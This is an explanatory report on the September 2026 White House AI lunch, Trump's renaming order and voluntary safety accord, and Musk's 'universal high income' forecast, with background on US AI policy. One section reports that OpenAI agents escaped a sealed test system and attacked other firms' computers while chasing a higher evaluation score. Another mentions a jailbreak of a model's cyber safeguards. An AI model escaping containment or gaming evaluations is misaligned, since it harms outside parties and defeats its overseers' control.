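# The White House AI lunch of 29 September 2026 and Elon Musk's prediction of an age of abundance

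## The politics of AI in Washington before 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House, signed a voluntary safety accord with six of them, and ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence (AI) "Super Intelligence". He had spent the previous twenty months fighting AI rules. After the lunch Elon Musk, who heads the rocket company SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI, stood beside Trump and told reporters that the most likely result of AI and robots is an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income". His prediction can already be partly checked against data on incomes, jobs and medicine.

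A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In the summer of 2026, frontier models included Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the company Anthropic, and GPT-5.6, from its rival OpenAI.

Superintelligence, in the technical sense, means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word with his 2014 book of that title. Trump's renaming order made the capitalised, two-word form the federal government's name for everything the law defines as artificial intelligence, including simple software.

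A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every person, large enough to cover basic needs. Unlike unemployment benefit and most welfare, it does not require people to have a low income or look for work. Musk's "universal high income" adapts the phrase to describe a standard of living well above the basic, though he has not said how much the income would be or how it would be paid.

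### From deregulation to early access

In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed another, which required agencies to review the actions they had taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American leadership in AI.

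In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 federal measures. Most aimed at speed, through lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. But the plan also had the Commerce Department evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and California and other states wrote their own. Companies complained that they might have to follow fifty different sets of rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous. States with laws on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the plan depended on the courts and on Congress passing the single national standard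 Trump wanted.

The administration changed its approach as AI models became good at hacking. Defense One, in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), linked the change to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually strong at finding software flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Such models help both the people who patch flaws and the people who exploit them, and the government wanted the defenders to get them first. In an early draft of a new executive order, the administration asked companies for 90 days of access to models before publication. The White House dropped the draft after industry complained of overregulation. About two weeks later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed a version that cut the request to 30 days.

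This was Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its central section gave officials 60 days to build a procedure. In outline, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, leads in using a classified test to decide which models are strong enough at cyber tasks to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

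The order's test covers only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as in biology, wouldn't meet the threshold on that account. The order also says that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That is narrower than Defense One's description of the order as forbidding agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so an agency with a separate legal power over AI models could keep using it.

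Lawyers criticised the order from opposite sides within a week. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, saw the framework of a workable regime in the order but regretted that Trump had not made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected to how much the order left to executive discretion, outside ordinary rulemaking and its accountability. Four days after Heath's article appeared on 8 June, the government's actions clearly illustrated this concern.

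### Export controls and licensing in practice

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export controls, the rules that normally govern what American firms may supply to foreigners. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

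Anthropic said the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in this case those that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, which summarised the company's statement for clients, noted that Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right because the government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out.

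Both models returned on 1 July. In a second case, OpenAI had by then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described an administration that championed deregulation in public while its officials admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. It called the two episodes "improvised regulation".

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, goes further and calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system. Formally, no AI developer needs the government's permission before it acts. The argument for this term is that a company that has seen a rival lose its best product three days after launch has a strong incentive to show the government its next model early and wait for approval, even though the order makes this voluntary.

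Commerce had used the power against only one company, Anthropic, and for less than three weeks. Relations with Anthropic were already bad, as the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in March. It is less clear how the government would treat a developer it was on good terms with, and OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's. Still, the incentive is real, and "licensing in practice" seems a fair description of it, though not of the law. An ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria, but when Conner wrote on 13 October, the administration had still not released its framework. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether a company that joined could also show its models to foreign governments.

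### The companies ask for a slower pace

Some of the pressure for restraint came from AI developers. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of a sealed test system, got onto the internet and attacked the computers of other firms, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been working towards a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman told a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could "harden" against the new capabilities.

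A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of them. By the next day the count had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

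They turned to the government because they faced a prisoner's dilemma, the problem named in the Axios headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all held back. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, and the world becomes little safer because the rivals carry on. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The Trump administration had until then argued that international governance of AI would put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

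In September the argument reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked companies to slow the improvement of their models immediately.

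He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He warned that, left alone, this process could move faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. The damage had been slight, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is the forecast of one man with a large stake in the matter, and his essay gives no calculation to support the dates. The incident itself is better established, and Amodei acknowledged milder ones at other companies, including his own.

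His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that somebody independent can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with due attention to the difficulty of verifying it.

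He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also accepted that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China. Without the third step, that lead therefore limits how much time the first two can gain.

Musk endorsed the essay about an hour after it appeared at 10 a.m., followed by Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also promised outside evaluators access to OpenAI. Musk's support was surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. His full endorsement was "Dario is right". Anthropic is a rival of Musk's but also a major customer for his data centres, as Berkowitz noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*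 (2026).

Many people distrusted the calls for a slowdown. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped by the regulated companies to suit themselves. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

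Karpf's objection is harder to answer than Sacks's. Anthropic could meet the dare, at least in part, by letting the evaluators in. But it had a lead, and common limits on progress would tend to protect whoever was ahead when they took effect. Amodei answered that governments should require the first step of every frontier company, and in November he followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. The second step also raised a legal problem, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support, but within a week of the slowdown calls, chatbot subscribers sued four of the companies over them.

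Trump was unmoved at first and blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. Members of Congress were more alarmed, and some begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems.

These people do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Amodei opens his essay with the belief that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and "create a world of abundance and empowerment". Musk endorsed the slowdown 17 days before he spoke of an age of abundance at the White House.

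### What voters wanted

The midterm elections, which would decide control of Congress, were five weeks away at the time of the lunch. On the same day, Quinnipiac University published *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a poll of 1,032 registered voters taken from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. In the poll, 71% of voters said they were more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, against 16% for a candidate who supported expanded development. When asked to choose, 79% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of the technology. Of those polled, 73% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and 58% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, while 25% approved.

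Gaps that wide exceed the margin of error, and another pollster had found similar results two weeks earlier. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57% of 1,000 respondents said Trump had handled AI poorly, up seven points since March, and 23% said he had handled it well. Opposition to a local data centre was a little lower in this poll, at 65%, and about a quarter of respondents were neither for nor against one. Even Republicans opposed one by 52% to 18%. Some of the opposition had little to do with the dangers Amodei described, since people's reasons included electricity bills, land use, and water and other resources.

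Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate survey published the day after the lunch, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies.

It was much less certain which party stood to gain. Voters in the Quinnipiac poll preferred the Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), however, reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September had given the Republicans a small edge. Opinion may have shifted in two weeks, or the polls' wording and samples may account for the difference. Many voters also seem to have had no settled view, since 29% of Quinnipiac's respondents saw no difference between the parties on AI or gave no opinion, the highest share for any of the seven issues in the poll.

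## The lunch, the guests and the order of the day

Trump spent most of Tuesday 29 September on AI. In the morning he spoke at a "Golden Age" event in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, a government hall on Constitution Avenue. He then had lunch with the technology executives at the White House and came out to talk to reporters with Musk beside him. By the evening both the renaming order and the accord were public.

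### Two events

CBS News' *Trump to headline "Golden Age" event with top officials, tech executives* first reported the "Golden Age" event on 24 September. CBS had seen invitation materials that listed Trump, Musk and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. All three were also at the lunch, so the two events are easy to confuse.

The lunch and the morning event at the Mellon Auditorium were separate, with different venues and guest lists. Trump had already been on stage at the auditorium, and the lunch was still to come, when *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reported on the morning's proceedings at 12:46 pm. *Trump Gathers World’s Richest CEOs to Tout “Golden Age” Economy* (2026), a hostile press release from the Democrats that same morning, also treats them as two events.

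Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, hosted the lunch jointly, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*. The administration itself seems to have organised the "Golden Age" event. Red Star News (2026), in *特朗普将在白宫宴请AI巨头*, a Chinese report published before dawn in Washington, quoted a message from Trump in the invitation that promised a first glimpse of America's future, but did not name the office that organised the event.

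The special guests named on the invitation were Musk, Huang, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir. The officials on the programme included Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Energy Secretary Chris Wright. A photograph in New Vision's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026) shows Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, also speaking at the event. Trump launched America.gov there, a website whose AI chatbot answers questions about federal services. The afternoon programme covered AI, energy and space, so the event presumably continued while he was at lunch.

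### The afternoon by the clock

Red Star News reported that the lunch was planned for 12:30 pm in the East Room, the largest room in the White House. Trump had held a state dinner there five days earlier for Xi Jinping, China's leader. The Red Star News article makes at least one mistake, as it says that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, works for Anthropic. Scribner's story suggests that the lunch started a little late. Most of the later times below are when news agencies published their reports, so the events could have happened earlier but not later.

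| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Trump launches America.gov at the Mellon Auditorium |
| 12:30 pm | Planned start of the lunch |
| By 3:37 pm | Trump announces the new official name for AI |
| By 3:56 pm | Trump tells reporters outside the West Wing that he and the executives have signed the accord |
| By 4:53 pm | Musk speaks to reporters beside Trump |
| 5:17 pm | The White House posts the renaming order |
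| About 5:25 pm | Trump posts the accord on Truth Social, his social network |

Musk used the new name before the White House had published the order adopting it. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti carried his words in *Маск заявил, что развитие ИИ приведет к эре изобилия* (2026), 24 minutes before the order went up. Trump had already announced the change, so Musk didn't need the order's text. RIA Novosti had reported the announcement more than an hour earlier, and Trump had been calling for the new name before that day.

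It is less clear whether Trump had signed the order by the time Musk spoke. Stanciuc's *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (2026), published the next day, describes Musk correcting himself to the name Trump "had signed into policy that day". That wording would fit a signing either before the two men came outside or later in the afternoon. Neither Stanciuc nor RIA Novosti gives a time.

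Trump also described the accord publicly before the document was available. By 3:56 pm, the Associated Press (AP) had published his account in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He said that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed a voluntary accord during the meeting, but the details were not yet available. The time of his Truth Social post is an estimate based on the post's number, which encodes when it was posted and appears in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The Straits Times published *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) at 6:48 pm, which is consistent with that estimate.

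For about an hour and a half, reporters had to rely on what Trump told them. The large group turned out to be six executives: Musk, Huang, Brockman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

### Who was there

Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained the RSVPs and published the fullest guest list, *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, on the morning of the lunch. They put the total at 31 and named 29 guests, 19 from business and ten from the administration. The other two are presumably Trump and Johnson.

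| Group | Guests |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Dario Amodei (chief executive, Anthropic); Greg Brockman (president, OpenAI); Elon Musk (SpaceX, Tesla); Sundar Pichai (chief executive, Google); Mark Zuckerberg (chief executive, Meta) |
| Chip makers | Jensen Huang (chief executive, Nvidia); Sanjay Mehrotra (chief executive, Micron); Lisa Su (chief executive, AMD); Hock Tan (chief executive, Broadcom) |
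| Software, cloud computing and security | Nikesh Arora (chief executive, Palo Alto Networks); Jeff Bezos (founder, Amazon); Brandon Rahbar Daniels (chief executive, Exiger); Alex Karp (chief executive, Palantir); Bill McDermott (chief executive, ServiceNow); Satya Nadella (chief executive, Microsoft); Shyam Sankar (chief technology officer, Palantir) |
| Investors | Brad Gerstner (chief executive, Altimeter); Chamath Palihapitiya (founder, Social Capital); David Sacks (Craft Ventures, formerly Trump's AI "czar") |
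| White House | JD Vance (vice president); Susie Wiles (chief of staff); Richard Walters (deputy chief of staff); Will Scharf (counsel); Michael Kratsios (science adviser); Sean Cairncross (national cyber director) |
| Departments and agencies | Scott Bessent (Treasury); Howard Lutnick (Commerce); Jay Clayton (national intelligence); Jared Isaacman (NASA) |

Some of these people may not have attended. Reports by Rugaber and colleagues after the lunch confirm that eight of the business guests (the six signers, Bezos and Nadella) were there, along with Vance, Bessent and Johnson. The press also gave a figure of nearly two dozen, which may have counted only the business guests, or some of those who accepted may not have come.

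Johnson was the only member of Congress on the list. John Thune, who leads the Republican majority in the Senate, had met Amodei on Capitol Hill the day before, but his name isn't there, and neither is that of any Democratic politician. There were no state officials, trade unionists or university researchers either. Whatever the lunch decided about regulating the AI industry, the industry and an administration friendly to it would decide between them. This is close to the arrangement Karpf objected to in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

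The most notable absentee was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He was at the company's annual conference in San Francisco, so Brockman came to the lunch and signed for OpenAI. Neither side seems to have intended a snub. Altman had been at the White House for the state dinner the week before, and on the day of the lunch he told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress". Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model on the Monday over safety concerns, but they do not connect this with his absence.

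Apple had nobody on the list, although its former chief executive, Tim Cook, had sat at Trump's table at the state dinner.

Trump posted the seating chart on Truth Social. According to AP reporters Rugaber and colleagues, it placed Huang on Trump's right and Musk on his left. *Trump’s $1.8 trillion AI summit table* (King, 2026) puts Musk on Trump's right. The AP version is safer because it cites the chart itself, and left and right are easy to swap on a table plan. Both accounts place Musk next to Trump. King adds that Vance and Johnson sat opposite the president, with Amodei near one end of the table and Brockman roughly across from him. The article's title refers to the tech guests' combined fortune, which King put at more than $1.8 trillion.

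### What the lunch was for

Johnson had given an official purpose about two weeks earlier. According to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026), he told reporters that the discussion would cover the companies' responsibility for safety and "what role, if any, the government has to play". Red Star News reports that he was looking for the right balance between innovation and regulation. He had already ruled out a moratorium, arguing that America would lose its edge over China, and he wanted the companies to regulate themselves.

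Trump, his co-host, had ruled out even more. In mid-September he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the week before the lunch he told the United Nations that the United States rejected global attempts to regulate AI. On the morning of 29 September he promised at the Mellon Auditorium that he would "never stifle" the technology. Johnson had said on the Monday that fears of AI were a Chinese psychological operation. A lunch with these two hosts probably could not have ended in anything stricter than a voluntary document.

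Reporters described the aim in different ways:

- Rugaber and colleagues' final version that night, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), said that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI.
- King described a discussion of how to outflank China and of the guardrails the technology needed.
- Isenstadt and Curi wrote beforehand that the administration wanted to rely on the industry's own expertise to set guardrails. They expected a "flashy gathering" with few specifics on regulation.
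- The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) likewise has Trump stressing self-regulation over government rules.

These descriptions overlap, but the aim of reassuring voters probably explains more of the day than any other. The administration did not want to regulate, while polls that week showed that most voters wanted stricter guardrails and no data centre near their homes. Trump addressed both concerns after the lunch. He spoke of "tremendous self-policing" by the companies and said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs where they built data centres. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular".

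But the lunch also had some substance. Trump had publicly mocked Amodei earlier in the month for posing as a little angel, then had him to dinner at the White House on Sunday 27 September. Red Star News reported that this was their first one-to-one meeting and that Trump had said AI regulation would be one of the topics. Two days later Amodei signed a document requesting outside checks on AI companies, which was at least in the spirit of his essay. He said the same day that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

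### Musk's return

Musk's attendance would have been surprising a year earlier. He ran the administration's cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency, until the end of May 2025. Within days he and Trump fell out in public, mainly over Trump's tax and spending bill, which Musk attacked for adding to the national debt.

On 4 September 2025, Price (2025) recalled the break as Trump was about to host another dinner for technology executives at the White House. Fortune (2025) counted 33 people at the dinner and noted that Musk and Huang were absent. Musk said he had been invited. At the 2026 lunch, the two men sat on either side of the president.

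Relations had improved by 19 November 2025, when Trump, Musk and Huang were photographed talking at a Saudi investment forum in Washington. *‘Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing’* (Boak, 2025) reported at the time that Trump was increasingly counting on the technology sector and AI. Musk sat at Trump's table, next to Melania Trump, at the state dinner for Xi on 24 September 2026, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026).

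By then each man had something to gain from the other. Trump wanted the AI industry's investment and public support. Musk's companies did business with the government, and America.gov, launched that morning, runs on his company's AI model, Grok, as well as on Google's Gemini. The two men still disagreed about the dangers of AI, at least in their public statements. Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in the same month that Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax, but he was evidently still invited to the lunch.

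## What Musk said and where the idea came from

Trump and his guests talked to reporters outside the West Wing for just under 32 minutes, and Trump did more than half of the talking. Musk spoke for 94 seconds, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). No other executive spoke longer, though Zuckerberg came within two seconds of him. Amodei spoke for 36 seconds.

### The remarks in order

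Musk began with "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me". Stanciuc reports that as Musk corrected himself to the new official name, someone nearby said "Superintelligence".

Musk then said that "by far the most likely outcome" was an age of abundance, in which people would have not just a universal basic income but a universal high income. He thought the medical benefits deserved more attention. With robots and superintelligence, he said, everyone in the world "can have better medical care than anyone here, including me". He then asked, "And wouldn't that be wonderful?" The fullest wording of these remarks is in a transcription that the commentator Nick Sortor posted on X with a video clip, which Mark (2026) reposted in *Elon wants f**king socialism*.

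"Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back.

The reporter pointed out that many working-age Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so people who lose their jobs can also lose access to care. Musk answered only the part about jobs. "Well, jobs are going to change," he said. "Jobs have always changed." He gave the example of human computers, whole buildings of people who did calculations by hand, such as working out bank interest, until digital machines replaced them. Musk didn't think anyone was "pining to go back" to that work, and he expected "an evolution of roles".

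Finally, he said that unemployment had not increased, citing Trump, and that there was "a tremendous demand for people". He said the most likely outcome was "incredibly beneficial", a future that people would want if they could see it.

The published versions differ in two places. Sortor's transcription omits the reporter, so Musk seems to bring up jobs unprompted. Sri (2026), who posted a separate transcription on Substack, puts the reporter's interjection straight after Musk's question, as Stanciuc does. Stanciuc has Musk describe the old job as work "in front of a computer", which spoils the example. Sortor and Sri both have "being a computer", which is surely right because Musk had used the same example before. Musk's remark about companies grading each other's homework concerned the accord.

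### Four claims

Musk ran together four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Probability.** "By far the most likely" is a statement about odds. It leaves room for a serious chance of something much worse. If abundance has an 80% chance, it is by far the most likely outcome, and there is still one chance in five of something else. Musk did not say what the something else might be.
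- **Income.** Everyone would live well above the basic level. That depends on how people share the output of AI and robots as well as on how much there is, since an economy can grow enormously while some of its members gain nothing.
- **Medicine.** Musk was the richest man in the world, so "including me" sets the bar at the best care that money can buy. But he said that everyone "can have" such care, which is weaker than saying that everyone will get it.
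- **Work.** Jobs would change, as they always had. This is the only one of the four that he supported with an argument, which consisted of one historical example and the current demand for workers.

Any of these could come true without the rest. Robots could make goods plentiful while most people had no work, and medicine could improve greatly without raising anyone's income. The claims about income and work are also in tension. If employers still want workers, most adults can earn a living, and it isn't obvious why everyone would need a universal income. In Musk's earlier statements, the universal high income was the answer to a world in which nobody had a job.

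Musk gave no date for his prediction, so it cannot be proven wrong. He also did not specify an amount or say who would pay.

He also did not explain how abundance would come about. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, describes the general idea as AI and robots producing so many goods and services that the economy could give everyone a much higher standard of living. This might work in two ways. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income.”* describes the first, in which prices fall until everyone can afford to live well. Nobody would have to send out cheques, but people would still need some money, even at very low prices.

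The other is that the government pays. Semafor links Musk's phrase to federal payments, and quotes him describing the problem they would solve as "the unemployment caused by AI". According to *An Era of Abundance?*, he has suggested that the government could issue cheques to citizens. This is the closest he has come to saying who would pay, but it doesn't specify an amount. None of this came up at the White House.

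### From no jobs to new jobs

Musk had used both phrases nearly three years earlier. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the British government's AI Safety Summit, he held a public conversation in London with Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister. He told Sunak that there would come a point where "no job is needed", although people could still work for their own satisfaction. He said AI could produce an age of abundance, with a universal high income instead of a basic one. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that he did not explain how the two incomes differed.

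Fortune (2026) reports that Musk has cited the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks as the inspiration for his predictions. Banks, who called himself a socialist, wrote about superintelligent AIs living alongside people in a post-scarcity society with no traditional jobs, where goods are so plentiful that nobody has to go without. The idea of paying everyone is also common in the AI industry. Altman has supported a basic income, and Semafor mentions his proposal for a "Universal Basic Compute", which would give Americans a share of computing power.

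Musk was blunter at the Viva Technology conference in Paris in May 2024, when somebody asked whether he worried about losing his job to AI. "In a benign scenario, probably none of us will have a job," he said, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. In that scenario, he said, there would be a universal high income and no shortage of goods or services. He gave this outcome an 80% chance.

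Musk first gave a timeline in November 2025, at the Saudi investment forum in Washington. He said work would be optional in 10 to 20 years and money would eventually stop being relevant. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune (2025) that she agreed labour was heading towards full automation, but she doubted his timeline because robotics was still limited and workplaces were adopting AI more slowly than expected.

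The forecast was awkward for the administration. Laura Ingraham of Fox News asked Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, what would happen if generations of Americans had no work. "I think there's always going to be work," Bessent replied, and added that more jobs had always followed rises in productivity. The Irish Times (2025) described Bessent as "flailing in the dark". Ten months later, Musk gave a reporter much the same answer as Bessent, with Trump beside him.

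In December 2025 the investor Ray Dalio said he was donating money to "Trump accounts", new savings accounts for American children, as the computer magnate Michael Dell and his wife Susan had done. HR Grapevine's *'All bets are off'* (2025) reports that Musk called the Dells' gift a nice gesture but thought it unnecessary, since "there will be no poverty in the future" and people would have no need to save.

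He repeated the advice to adults in January 2026 on *Moonshots*, the podcast of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Listeners shouldn't worry about putting money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years, he said, because "It won't matter." Fortune lists several other predictions from the conversation:

- By 2030 AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined.
- There would eventually be more humanoid robots than people.
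- Office jobs would go first. AI could already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", by which he meant physical work.
- People would have more than a high income. They would have a "you can have whatever you want" income.

In an exchange that Fortune recounted in June, Diamandis also asked Musk whether money was going to lose value just when he was about to have trillions of dollars. Musk more or less agreed.

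Musk also used the human computers in this earlier version, but there they showed how a whole occupation can disappear, while at the White House he used them to reassure people about their jobs. In *Elon Musk On AI Replacing Jobs*, an undated article on the website Rude Vulture, he describes the buildings full of people whose work one laptop can now do. He predicts that companies run entirely by AI "will demolish" the others, and that competition would force every firm to follow. Rude Vulture is not a strong source, but Hilotin reports a similar argument about competition from a 2026 talk with Diamandis.

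Hilotin takes Musk to mean that demand for human labour could stay strong during the transition, which is compatible with work becoming optional at the end of it. But Rude Vulture quotes Musk as expecting the transition to bring a "bumpy" few years, with "universal high income and social unrest simultaneously", which is far more disruptive than an evolution of roles.

The occasion probably explains more. Musk was answering a hostile question next to Trump, who had just been talking about low unemployment and whose party faced elections in five weeks. Within a month Musk was back to his older view. In October he was the first guest on *The Builders*, a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, in *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), summarised his picture of the future as one in which human labour and traditional money lose all meaning.

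Months of cutting federal spending had convinced Musk that the government would never fix its own finances, and he told Isaacson that "the only way" to solve the national debt was "with AI and robots" (Allen, 2026, in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). He went further in an interview released on 6 December, saying that only "superintelligence robots" could save the United States and other countries from bankruptcy and "total societal collapse" (Welch, 2026, in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*).

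In September Musk had described abundance as a pleasant outcome that would probably happen, but by December he was describing it as something the country could not do without. This also makes the lack of a named payer more important. If the government sends out the cheques, and it is bankrupt without robots, then the robots' output has to cover both the debt and the high income.

### His odds of catastrophe

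Musk has talked about disaster for at least as long as he has talked about abundance. In March 2024, at Diamandis's Abundance Summit, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, and said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had become one of the technology's best-known critics. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he spoke of "only a 20% chance of annihilation".

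These figures fit the 80% chance he gave in Paris for a world of plenty. They also fit what he said at the White House, since an outcome with an 80% chance is "by far the most likely". He need not have changed his estimate between 2024 and September 2026. He may have told reporters only about the likely outcome and left out the one-in-five chance of annihilation, which most people would consider more important.

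In his later statements, Musk no longer gave a number and sounded more resigned. His advice was to "enjoy the ride" in an interview recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). In September he endorsed Amodei's slowdown, and in October he told Isaacson that the chance of an existential threat was not zero but that nobody could stop the process any more.

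InternetUA gives his reasoning at some length. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to the big technology companies, and he now thinks that this sped up the race. A split inside OpenAI then produced Anthropic, which sped it up further. Since he could not stop the race, he preferred to take part in it and try to steer it. He wants AI to have two qualities above all:

- It should seek the truth. Forcing an AI to believe contradictory things could drive it mad, he argues, and his example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and also to hide its existence from them, and concludes that it is safest to deliver them dead.
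- It should be curious. A curious AI would want humanity to survive and spread to other planets, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

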